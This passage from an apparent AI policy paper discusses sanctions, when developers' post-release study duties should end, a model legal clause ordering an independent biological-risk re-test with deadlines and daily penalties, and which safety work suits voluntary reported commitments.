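Sanctions could restrict a model's use as well as impose financial penalties. McKernon and colleagues would require businesses to check that any frontier model they use is on the register. A similar rule could stop businesses from adopting a model while its developer has a study overdue. Limiting the rule to new customers would avoid disrupting hospitals and other organisations that already rely on the model.

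### When the duty ends

A company's duty to study its model should end when an official confirms that the report has answered the question. If the company made that decision, it could declare a weak study complete, and if the law set only an expiry date, the company could wait for that date without finishing the study.

Like the FDA, the official also needs the power to excuse a company from a study that has become impossible or useless, but should have to publish the reasons. If the developer has replaced the model, the official should be able to move the study to the successor. If companies abandon more and more studies after launching new versions, officials are probably excusing them too easily.

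Duties to test on a schedule need a different rule for when they end, because another test is always due. For models whose tests leave significant uncertainty, Anderljung and colleagues suggest a monitoring period of perhaps 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerged, the model could be reclassified as posing no severe risk. This would save money on old models. But a developer that hardly looked for problems could also find no such evidence, so the law should require a minimum number of completed tests during the period. It should also let officials reopen the case if new tools appear.

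*Certified Safe* takes the stricter view that safety duties continue for as long as the model is in use. The Code follows neither approach exactly, because its six-monthly updates depend on how the model ranks among the company's other models.

### A model clause

The following clause covers one study, the biology re-test. "The Director" is the head of whatever agency enforces the law, and all dates run from the day the developer receives the order.

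> 1. *Order.* The Director may order a study of a covered model after finding in writing that new information gives reason to suspect that the model could materially help someone make a biological weapon, and that existing test results do not settle the question. New information includes published research, evidence about a similar model and new tools, even if the developer has not changed the model.
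> 2. *Question.* The study must measure how well the model performs the biology tasks named in the order, using the best software publicly available on the date of the order, and compare the results with those of a reference model named in the order.
> 3. *Evaluator.* The Director appoints an evaluator that is independent of the developer. The developer pays the reasonable cost to the Director, who pays the evaluator.
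> 4. *Access.* The developer must give the evaluator the public version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning that either version writes. It must preserve both versions until the duty ends.
> 5. *Dates.*
>    - Day 10: the developer gives access and pays the estimated cost.
>    - Day 15: the evaluator sends the Director a study plan.
>    - Day 25: the Director approves or amends the plan.
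>    - Day 65: the evaluator finishes testing.
>    - Day 75: the evaluator sends the final report to the Director and the developer.
>    - Day 90: the developer states in writing how it will respond, and the Director publishes the question, method and conclusion, leaving out details that would help someone cause harm.
> 6. *Extensions.* The Director may extend a date if the developer asks before it passes and shows that an unforeseeable event outside its control directly caused the delay. A shortage of money, staff or computing power does not qualify, and neither does the release of another model. The public register must keep showing the original date.
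> 7. *Penalty.* If the developer misses a date for its own duties or obstructs the evaluator, it owes $1 million or 0.01% of its annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for each day until it complies. Payment does not end the duty.
> 8. *End.* The duty ends when the Director confirms in writing that the report answers the question, or publishes reasons for releasing the developer because the study is no longer feasible or useful. If the developer replaces the model first, the Director may extend the study to its successor.

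If the developer refused access, the Director would know on day 10. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would owe $2 million a day, so its total would pass $40 million on the 21st day of default. If the evaluator was late through its own fault, the developer would owe nothing and the Director could appoint another evaluator.

The clause would need definitions and a right of appeal. For "covered model", drafters could borrow from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), which counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the computing threshold, so a company could not stay below it by splitting the training into stages. An appeal should not automatically suspend the access and preservation duties, or the developer could use it to delay them until the model is no longer in use.

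The clause requires the developer to state its response, but not to fix anything. Requiring a fix would take a separate power to restrict the model, like the European Commission's. With separate powers, officials can order a study on reasonable suspicion and need stronger evidence only to remove a product from the market.

### What to leave as a reported commitment

Some useful work would make a poor legal requirement. A company might offer to invent a better way of finding jailbreaks, for example, but nobody can promise that research will succeed. If companies were fined for failing, they would choose goals they were sure to reach. Studies that don't test a specific suspicion, such as a broad search for unexpected uses, are also hard to define precisely enough to prove a breach.

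Long-term studies of AI's effects on society, such as whether doctors lose skill after years of relying on it, may also suit voluntary commitments, because no single company could fairly be blamed for a delay. Several companies could promise money and data for a study run by a university. Voluntary commitments may also suit many figures on use by industry, because the developer may not have them and competitors would like to see them.

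A company that makes such a promise should still have to report on it. It should state the study's question and due date, report its progress every six months, and have an outside body confirm that the work is finished. The law could allow fines for failing to report, but not for failing to complete the study. As with drug commitments, the public register should keep showing the original date even if the company abandons the study.

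Promises are least suitable where a company could lose its main product because of a bad result. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes this point about contracts for supervising AI laboratories. Such contracts bind only those who sign them and can fail when a company would lose years of work. The paper proposes that investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, but it still supports using contracts to build expertise while lawmakers write the law.

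The category should be able to change as evidence arrives. For example, a broad search for unexpected uses might find that a model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. The official would then have a specific suspicion and could require a study of that question, while the broad search continued as a commitment.
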